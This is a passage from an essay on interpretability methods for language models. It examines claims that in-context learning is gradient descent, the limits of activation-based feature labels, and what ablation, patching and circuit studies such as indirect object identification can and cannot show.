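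Step 4 needs evidence from real models. Shen and colleagues point out that in models like GPT and LLaMa each token can draw only on the tokens before it, but this restriction doesn't guarantee sensitivity to order. The query comes last and can attend to every example, so a single simplified attention layer with no information about position would add up the examples regardless of their order. Earlier studies had found that order matters in practice, and Shen and colleagues also measured its effect.

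They gave LLaMa-7B eight labelled examples from AGNews, a set of news stories sorted by topic, in ten random orders. For each order they recorded the probability of every token in the vocabulary, then added up how much each probability varied between orders. They also trained the same model on the same examples with gradient descent and two common variants, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. The output varied much more with the order of the examples in the prompt than with their order in training. The same was true of Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

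Ten orders are a small sample of the 40,320 possible ones, but step 4 needs only two that give different outputs. Shen and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent in every pretrained transformer, on every task. The second is that some transformer weights make them equivalent. If the algorithm is full-batch descent, one model that gives different outputs for different orders is enough to refute the first hypothesis. It doesn't refute the second, and Shen and colleagues grant that the first may have been too strong.

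### Changing the algorithm

A defender can reply that the algorithm is a kind of gradient descent that does depend on order. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, worked out what happens in a simplified transformer whose weights they set by hand. If all the examples can attend to one another, each layer performs one step of full-batch descent. If each example can attend only to itself and earlier ones, as in GPT, then every position j has its own weights wⱼ, and layer l updates them by

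wⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ = wⱼ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + (η/n) Σᵢ≤ⱼ (yᵢ − wᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾xᵢ) xᵢᵀ

where n is the number of examples. The sum stops at j, so the first positions work from very few examples, and their errors feed into later positions. As layers are added, the weights approach those that online gradient descent would produce. Order now matters, as it does in LLaMa. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) fits this picture. Models with the GPT restriction turned out to be more sensitive to order than models without it, and the suggested cause is the restriction itself.

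Bechtel and McCauley would recognise this use of a mismatch. The two descriptions differ about order, which counts against one algorithm and suggests another that researchers can test next.

Shen and colleagues anticipated the reply, so they included SGD and Adam, and they consider it unlikely that in-context learning is equivalent even to variants of gradient descent. But they didn't test quite the version that Dai and colleagues had in mind, which trained on each example once, in the order of the prompt. Shen and colleagues instead trained for 200 passes and checked the results every 20. They also found that sensitivity to order fell as training went on, so a single pass might have come closer to in-context learning. Comparing a single ordered pass with in-context learning on a prompt in the same order, separately for each order, would settle this.

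### Transformers built or trained for the purpose

The weaker hypothesis, that some transformers learn in context by gradient descent, has good support. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives weights that make one simplified attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent, and small transformers trained on regression problems behave similarly. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a result by Ahn and colleagues that the best weights for such a problem implement one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before using it, and that each layer in a stack can perform one step.

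Whether ordinary language models do the same is a separate question, because nobody trains them on long runs of regression problems. Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed weights are far sparser than real ones. At LLaMa's scale, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero. This objection is weakened by the fact that a copy of the construction with its residual stream rotated would behave the same way and have few zeros. Another of their objections is harder to answer. One constructed matrix contains the step size divided by the number of examples, and it is unclear how a model with fixed weights could adjust that value to each prompt.

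The main positive evidence about ordinary language models was the similarities that Dai and colleagues reported. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of the comparisons with untrained transformers, which can't learn in context. One measure compares the directions in which prompting and finetuning shift the attention layers' outputs. On four of five tasks, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one. A second measure compares changes in attention weights, and there the trained model scored higher on three of the five tasks, on one of them by 0.31 to 0.05. The similarities in the first measure, at least, can therefore be explained without in-context learning.

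Deutch and colleagues found a second mismatch. Examples in a prompt can affect layer 5 only through layers 1 to 4. In finetuning, the change to layer 5's weights also depends on the later layers, because the error is measured at the output and passes back through them. To remove this mismatch, Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns from its own error. This raised the average score on the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17 and on the second from 0.27 to 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match. The fit improved, but most of the gap remained.

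### A coarser reading of "is"

When Bechtel and McCauley defended comparisons between species, they advised matching the "grain" of the two descriptions, so that a coarse account of hunger is paired with a coarse account of the brain. A defender of the gradient-descent claim can similarly say that "is" may mean only that a mathematical description of one process also fits the other, and that differences in how the processes run don't count.

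Recent work mostly defends the claim in this form. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that a transformer block's response to examples is the same as its response without them after a certain change to its MLP weights. Let a be the attention output without the examples, a′ the output with them, and W the first MLP matrix. The change is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

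and multiplying it out confirms that (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never carries out this update. They also show that, as the examples come in, the successive updates can be written as gradient descent with a new loss function at each step.

Dherin and colleagues add that any sequence of additive changes to a matrix can be written as gradient descent, which considerably weakens that last result. If the change is G and the step size is h, the loss −tr(GᵀW)/h has gradient −G/h, so one step adds exactly G. On this reading, no experiment could show that a sequence of weight changes was not gradient descent. They therefore say the content of their result lies in what the gradient measures, the effect of each new token on the attention output.

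Even so, their update differs from ordinary finetuning because it contains a and therefore depends on the query, whereas finetuning changes the weights once for all queries. The difference disappears in a special case that Dherin and colleagues work out, where simplified attention and suitably chosen weights make the update amount to one full-batch step on the squared error, whatever the query is.

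*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) extends the equivalence to softmax attention. The layer's output equals the result of one gradient step in a "reference model", a linear model that works on transformed inputs. Shen and colleagues' argument doesn't refute this equivalence. The result of a single step can be independent of the order of the examples while the whole network's output still depends on it, because the vectors that represent the examples in later layers already depend on what came before them in the prompt.

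The coarser claim is still tenable, but it supports fewer inferences than the strict identity would. In linear regression, full-batch gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches the best possible fit to the examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, notes that the online version found under the GPT restriction has no such guarantee, and Ding and colleagues proved that it may miss the best fit however many examples the prompt contains. A developer told that in-context learning is gradient descent might expect longer prompts to keep bringing the model closer to the best answer, but the mathematical equivalence gives no reason to expect this. The developer might also not bother to check the order of the examples, which the tests on LLaMa-7B give a reason to do.

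## Does what a component responds to show what it causes?

Most labels for model components start from the observation that a component is active on texts with something in common, which is a simpler observation than those behind the comparisons with gradient descent. If a neuron is active on mentions of years, researchers may call it a year neuron. Their readers will then expect it to affect how the model works out a date, although the researchers have only observed what the neuron responds to.

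### Reverse inference

Neuroscientists face a similar problem. In a typical brain-imaging experiment, people perform a task that involves a known mental process, and the experimenter records which brain areas become active. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, pointed out that many papers also reason in the other direction, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. These papers conclude that a new task involves a mental process because it activates an area that was active during that process in earlier studies. One study of rats, for example, found more activity in the striatum during the suckling of pups than after a dose of cocaine. Other studies had linked the striatum to reward, so the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

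As a deduction, this commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since other processes may activate the same area. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. If A means that the area is active and F means that the process is taking place, then

P(F | A) = P(A | F) P(F) / [P(A | F) P(F) + P(A | not F) P(not F)]

Suppose that F takes place in 100 of 1,000 cases, and that an area is active in 80% of those 100 and 20% of the other 900. The area is then active in 80 cases with F and 180 without it, so F takes place in only about 31% of the cases where the area is active. If the area were active in 2% of the cases without F, that share would be about 82%. The share depends heavily on how often the area is active without F, which a list of the occasions when F activated it doesn't show.

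Poldrack estimated the selectivity of Broca's area, a region that neuroscientists associate with language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8%). Activity there therefore multiplies the odds that a task involves language by about 2.3. This raises a starting probability of 50% to 69%, which by a common convention counts as weak evidence. Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a multiplier of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide.

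Interpretability researchers can measure a neuron's selectivity on as many texts as they like. Suppose they find a neuron that is active on every mention of a year and on nothing else. They can then infer with certainty that a text which activates the neuron mentions a year. But this inference about the text doesn't show what effect, if any, the neuron's activity has on the model's output.

The arithmetic of an MLP neuron shows why. If we leave out constants and rescaling, the neuron's activation is

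a = σ(w_in · h)

where h is the incoming vector and σ is the nonlinear function, and the neuron then adds a · w_out to the residual stream. The weights w_in fix which inputs activate the neuron, and the separate weights w_out fix what it contributes. A researcher could replace w_out with zeros, or with any other vector, and the neuron would still be active on exactly the same texts. Sparse autoencoder features have a similar division, with an encoder that determines when a feature is active and a decoder that determines its direction. Training sets both halves and may well make them correspond, but whether it does so in a particular case is something researchers have to test.

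### Information, use and misrepresentation

People often go from what a component responds to, to what function it has, by saying that it "represents" something. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three conditions that such a claim should meet. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property for some input. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a strict definition.

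The misrepresentation condition exists so that representations can explain mistakes. Suppose BERT, a 2018 language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something inside the model can indicate "verb" when the word is a noun.

A successful probe establishes the information condition, and the reason is a short inequality. Let Z be the property, h the activations, and L the probe's expected loss, which is its average penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Then

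I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the information the activations carry about the property. No probe can have an expected loss below the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that the information is there. If a property has two equally likely values, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe loss of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it.

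This calculation involves neither the later layers nor the output. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several sciences, argues that information in one brain area plays no part in producing or explaining behaviour if no other area can draw on it. Similarly, in a transformer, the vector at an early token after the last layer feeds only into the prediction at that token's own position. A probe might read the topic of the text from that vector, but the vector can't affect the word that the model adds at the end.

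Harding proposes testing whether a model uses information by removing it from the activations, leaving them otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the model does worse. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it uses information about which nouns are singular, erasing that information should make the two verbs about equally probable. This test has two problems. First, nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so Harding asks for an intervention that reduces the information available to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. Second, the same activations carry other information, such as the sentence's grammatical structure, which the intervention may also damage. Ablation and patching face versions of both problems when used to test a component's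 role.

A probe doesn't establish the misrepresentation condition either. If it reads "verb" from the activations for "waltzes", the mistake may come from the probe, so researchers would still have to show that the later layers treat the word as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits this condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. But it keeps conditions similar to Harding's information and use conditions, so a probe alone still wouldn't be enough to establish representation.

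### Machine-written labels for neurons

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote each label, such as "days of the week", based on passages that activated the neuron. The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label, and scored the label by how well the predictions correlated with the actual activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested these labels by observation and by intervention.

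For the observational test, they drew 300 neurons at random from the 0.6% whose labels scored at least 0.8. They took each label to mean that the neuron would be active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted their labels. For example, the "days of the week" neuron was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Labels assigned to neurons at random did far worse, so GPT-4's labels did contain information.

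Huang and colleagues also explain how a bad label can get a high score. The scoring used ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001", half of what the label implies is false. The mistake would show up only if "2001" happened to occur in one of the five random passages, which is very unlikely.

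Huang and colleagues' intervention test used tasks that depend on the labelled concept, covering numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tested both single neurons and groups of neurons with similar labels. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, though number labels did somewhat better. Intervening on a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in the expected way on any task.

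A third way of choosing neurons did much better than the labels. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to the relevant tokens in the test sentences and how weakly to other tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the causal effect. What the neurons responded to was therefore a useful guide to what they caused, at least in groups of hundreds and when measured on the task itself, though the English summaries lost most of that usefulness.

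### Features whose inputs and outputs need different labels

Sparse autoencoder features are supposed to be better units than neurons, but researchers usually label them the same way, from the passages that activate them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this can miss. One feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it shifted the model's output towards war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would suggest alone.

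The researchers compared the usual labels with labels that a language model wrote from a feature's outputs. One kind of output label used the tokens that score highest when the feature's direction is multiplied by the model's final matrix. The other used the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature. The comparison covered thousands of features and neurons in versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2.

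A label passed the input test if sentences written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than neutral sentences did. For the output test, the researchers generated three sets of texts, one while amplifying the feature and two while amplifying other features chosen at random. A language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels based on inputs generally did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins, up to 15–30%. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

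Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input and output labels by hand for 100 features from Gemma 2. The labels were similar for 41 of them. For 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label. For another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13 they had no clear relation. One feature in the last group responded to mentions of notable places and organisations, while its output label was about self-reflection and purpose. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so it may understate how often input and output labels disagree in general.

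Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how probable the listed tokens become when they strongly amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience,". Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the opposite pattern, and few features scored high on both.

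A feature with a low input score is activated by tokens other than the ones its direction favours. A feature in layer 22 of the smaller model had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its favoured tokens were forms of "hair", and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A label based on its activating tokens would probably have missed this effect.

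A feature can respond to a word without mainly causing the model to write that word. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", and its direction also favoured "primary". Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was nearly zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", with only an occasional "primary", as if "primary" had been the previous word. This effect fits the claim that the feature represents the current word as "primary". It counts only against the further claim that the feature's main effect is to make the model write "primary". "The primary feature" could therefore be a good name or a misleading one, depending on which claim a reader takes from it.

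Choosing features by output score made steering more effective. On AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it follows instructions, features from layer 20 of the larger model averaged 0.293 without any selection. Those with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546. In layer 31 the average rose from 0.387 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their results with AxBench's published scores, and their own rerun scored higher than those even without selection. Because selection works by discarding features, it doesn't help with a concept whose only known feature has a low output score.

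### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

If a label describes something a network learned to do, the same labelling method should fail on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on copies with randomised weights, had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by how well they predicted where the features were active.

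Trained and randomised networks had similar scores in many settings. Their curves overlapped for the model with 6.9 billion parameters, while the gap between them was wider in the smallest models. The method failed on a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

The labels for the random networks could have been accurate about what the features responded to, even though the networks could not predict text. A random network still gives each word its own consistent vector, and the layers above may preserve enough of the difference between words for an autoencoder to detect it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks were mostly active on one token or a few. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers only in the trained models. A high label score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned,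 but how widely the feature's activity spreads across different tokens provides some evidence.

Probes have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they made many comparisons without correcting for the number. Méloux and colleagues passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

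They propose comparing each result with the results from many randomised copies of the same network:

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if it beats every copy. Sentiment probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained BERT, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Part-of-speech probes met that standard only on the middle layers.

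The sentiment result shows that beating chance is too low a standard, since a random network can meet it just by keeping different words apart. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and the test can easily miss a real difference, because a single random copy that does as well as the trained model would raise p to 0.095. Passing the stricter test against random copies would be evidence that training made the property easier to decode, but not that the model uses it.

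### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

The feature itself can be in doubt, not only its label, because researchers choose how many features an autoencoder can have, and this choice affects which features they find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined the hope that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains no unit that breaks down into smaller ones.

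Researchers compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by moving features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which showed that it had been missing information. Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller autoencoder already had similar features, so the same information was included twice.

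The overlapping features didn't always match one to one. Earlier research had found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of characters, split into three in a larger autoencoder: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Leask and colleagues also found features that seemed to combine several from a smaller autoencoder. They illustrate why with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and would need two to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn nine, one for each combination, and describe the same square with a single feature. Training penalises active features, so it favours the nine combined features even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

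Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The size of the autoencoder matters for causal claims even when every label is accurate. In the example with shapes, a researcher using the small autoencoder could suppress "blue" and expect an effect on everything blue. A researcher using the large one would find "blue square", and suppressing it should not affect blue circles. If the second researcher had looked only at squares, she might have labelled her feature "blue" and wrongly expected suppressing it to affect everything blue. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Claims about "the feature for X" should therefore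 specify which autoencoder the feature came from.

### Responses as a source of hypotheses

Response-based labels are still useful for searching for features, much as Poldrack defended reverse inference as a way of discovering hypotheses. Suppose that 10 of an autoencoder's 16,000 features steer a model towards some concept, and that 100 features respond to the concept, including 5 of the 10. Only 5% of the responsive features would steer the model, so a feature's response would be a poor substitute for testing whether it steers. But a researcher who tested those 100 features would find 5 that steer the model, whereas 100 features chosen at random would probably include none.

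Searches like this have worked. Arad and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers' use of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to steer a model towards talking about the bridge. More systematic evidence suggests that what a feature responds to is a usable but imperfect guide to what it causes. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined the common practice of choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a target behaviour. It found that, across several methods and tasks, the top-ranked features were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions were similar to the direction of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about as well as one another. A probe's direction also comes from observed activations, so observation can help to find features that the ranking misses.

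Arad and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that input activations do little to predict which features will be good for steering. Huang and colleagues found that neurons which responded to a concept had large effects on tasks involving it, but they measured a different kind of effect. They changed activations while the model was processing a number or a place name in its prompt, and checked whether the model then behaved as if the prompt contained a different one. Arad and colleagues amplified a feature in prompts unrelated to the concept, and checked whether the model started writing about it. The "primary" feature would do well on something like the first test and badly on the second. What a component responds to may be a better guide to how the model handles a concept in its input than to what the model will write, although the experiments also used different models and different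 kinds of component.

Researchers who want to steer with a feature can check its output directly by computing its output score, which takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept. In Arad and colleagues' sample, a cut-off of just 0.01 removed about 60% of the features.

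## What does removing or replacing a component show?

Ablation and patching measure a component's effects directly, so researchers don't have to infer them from what the component responds to. Researchers often then call the component "necessary" or "sufficient" for a behaviour. Each word summarises the outcome of a particular kind of experiment, although both sound like general facts about the component.

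### Necessary to maintain, sufficient to restore

Patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. In noising, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one component its activation from the corrupted prompt. In denoising, she runs the model on the corrupted prompt but gives the component its clean activation. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Ablation is similar to noising because it also removes something from a working run.

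Noising (corrupting a component) and denoising (restoring one) can identify different components. For example, a small circuit might recognise the phrase "Nobel Peace" using a head that carries "Nobel" forward and a neuron that combines it with "Peace". Corrupting either one breaks the circuit, so noising finds both. Restoring the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, so denoising finds only the neuron.

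Restoring an activation can leave the output unchanged even when the component carries relevant information. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, for example, the head carries some of the relevant information but not all of it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, gives a common but mistaken explanation of such null results, that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere".

Whether a component counts as necessary depends on the inputs, the measure of the output and the replacement value, because the effect size depends on all three. A head that copies names may be essential for predicting a name but have no effect when the next word is a number. A patch may halve the gap between two answers' scores without changing which answer scores higher, so a researcher who measures the gap finds a large effect and one who counts changed answers finds none.

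The replacement value needs the most thought. When Wang and colleagues removed heads from GPT-2 small, they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They used an average rather than zero because later layers may rely on the average output as a constant. Their test sentences all contain a repeated name, so an average over those would still have carried the information that some name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) later showed that the score of the circuit they found is highly sensitive to choices like this one.

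### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even when removing a component has a clear effect, the effect may suggest the wrong role. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari game console while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

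Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that there is a Donkey Kong transistor, as a researcher who didn't know how processors work might. The effect claim, that Donkey Kong won't run without the transistor, is true even though the claim that the transistor's role is specific to Donkey Kong is false.

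"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor could have been made to repeat a single operation, such as one sum, at every step. A game uses many functions at once, so its failure doesn't show which of them the removed transistor served.

If damage to one brain area impairs task A but not task B, task A may simply be harder, in which case damage almost anywhere would affect it first. Neuropsychologists have a stricter test, called a double dissociation, which also requires that damage to a different area impair B and spare A. A difference in difficulty can't explain both results. In the classic example, people with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Component-Level Lesioning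 of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) uses these two disorders as a model for experiments on AI.

A double dissociation is good evidence that two abilities don't depend on all the same parts, but weaker evidence about what those parts do. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two games are doubly dissociated, but neither transistor's function is to run a particular game.

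Circuits in language models often aren't even specific in this sense. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. For each task, they identified a circuit made up of the heads and MLP layers that mattered most. On most tasks, ablating this circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, so the circuit was necessary by the usual standard. They then tested each task with the other tasks' circuits ablated. With one method of finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

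The circuits were unspecific because they consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but they varied between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for an example were among those that recurred across the task.

Experiments modelled on aphasia also have mixed results. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damaging attention causes different patterns of language errors than damaging MLPs. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can isolate components for functions such as grammatical fluency, but that the impairments from damaging them are heavily entangled.

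### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

Wang and colleagues went beyond testing whether parts were necessary and tried to find every head that helps the model complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and to say what each head contributed. This task is called indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to list the names, cross out any that appear twice, and output the one that remains.

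"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's contribution along some routes through the network but not others. It starts from the name mover heads, then identifies heads that change where the name movers attend, and then heads that supply those heads with information. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | What its heads do |
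|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Signal the same repetition by attending to the position after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
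| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Some of the evidence concerns a component's role, not only whether it has an effect. When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads, the name movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John", as the proposed role implies. The signal from the S-inhibition heads might have steered the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where it first appeared. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues built sentences that reversed one kind of information while keeping the other. Position mattered more than the name, though both had an effect.

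The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should lead it to the wrong name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra sentence about John didn't have this effect, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

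To test the circuit as a whole, they ablated every head outside it. The remaining heads kept 87% of the average logit gap, a measure of what they call faithfulness. The claim is that these heads are sufficient for the task, given the parts of the model left intact. Those parts included the MLPs, and the model couldn't do the task at all when every MLP after the first was removed.

### Backup heads and self-repair

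When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit gap fell by only 5%. Removing heads that copy the name to the output should ruin the model's performance, but the backup heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues classed the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal as backups. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names or mainly to "John". Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

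The name movers as a group are hardly necessary by the noising test, even though they account for much of the direct effect on the answer in the undamaged model. Both can be true because ablation compares the normal model with a damaged one, which may work differently.

Later research found the same effect beyond this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer while a model recalls facts increases the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the model partly compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers. The same partial repair appeared in other models of various sizes. A small drop after an ablation may therefore understate what a head contributes, by an amount that varies between heads.

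*The Hydra Effect* raises the question of which layer is responsible for an output, the one that normally produces it or the one that compensates when the first is removed. The answer seems to depend on what someone wants to know. The first layer produced the output in the intact model, so it belongs in an account of how the model got its answer. Anyone who plans to remove a behaviour by deleting components needs to know about both layers.

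### When either of two heads is enough

A minimal example shows why testing components one at a time can fail. Suppose that heads h₁ and h₂ each have the value 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. The model's score is 1 if it does the task and 0 if it doesn't, and how much one head matters depends on how the two combine:

| How the heads combine | Drop from corrupting one head | Gain from restoring one head |
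|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: max(h₁, h₂) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Both are needed: min(h₁, h₂) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Each adds half: (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 1 − ½ = ½ | ½ − 0 = ½ |

In the top row, removing either head alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests each one separately would conclude that neither matters. But removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0. Automated circuit searches have the same problem. If a program deletes every component whose removal makes no difference, it will delete h₁, which makes h₂ essential, and then report a circuit containing only h₂. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) built toy transformers with all three arrangements and confirmed that noising misses heads when either is enough, while denoising misses them when both are needed.

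Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, which interpretability researchers usually take for granted. Under this theory, developed by David Lewis, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. When several causes are each enough to produce an effect, the effect doesn't depend on any one of them, so tests based on dependence miss them all. The backup heads differ slightly because they do most of their copying only after the regular heads are removed, but the test result is the same.

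Lewis also counted something as a cause if it fails this test directly but a chain of dependences links it to the effect. Mueller points out that such chains can be misleading too. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of ducking and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

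A component may affect an intermediate step without affecting the output. Earlier researchers studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. They found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but no components earlier in the network that feed into it, because they kept only components that changed the output. Mueller instead measured effects on the layer 3 feature, and found earlier features that respond to particular numbers and to lists of numbers. The resulting circuit was larger, however, and included less informative features, such as one for numbered citations.

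One remedy for missed causes is to patch in both directions and compare. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the results differ by an interaction term:

noising effect = denoising effect + I

I = Y(clean) − Y(only h restored) − Y(only h corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

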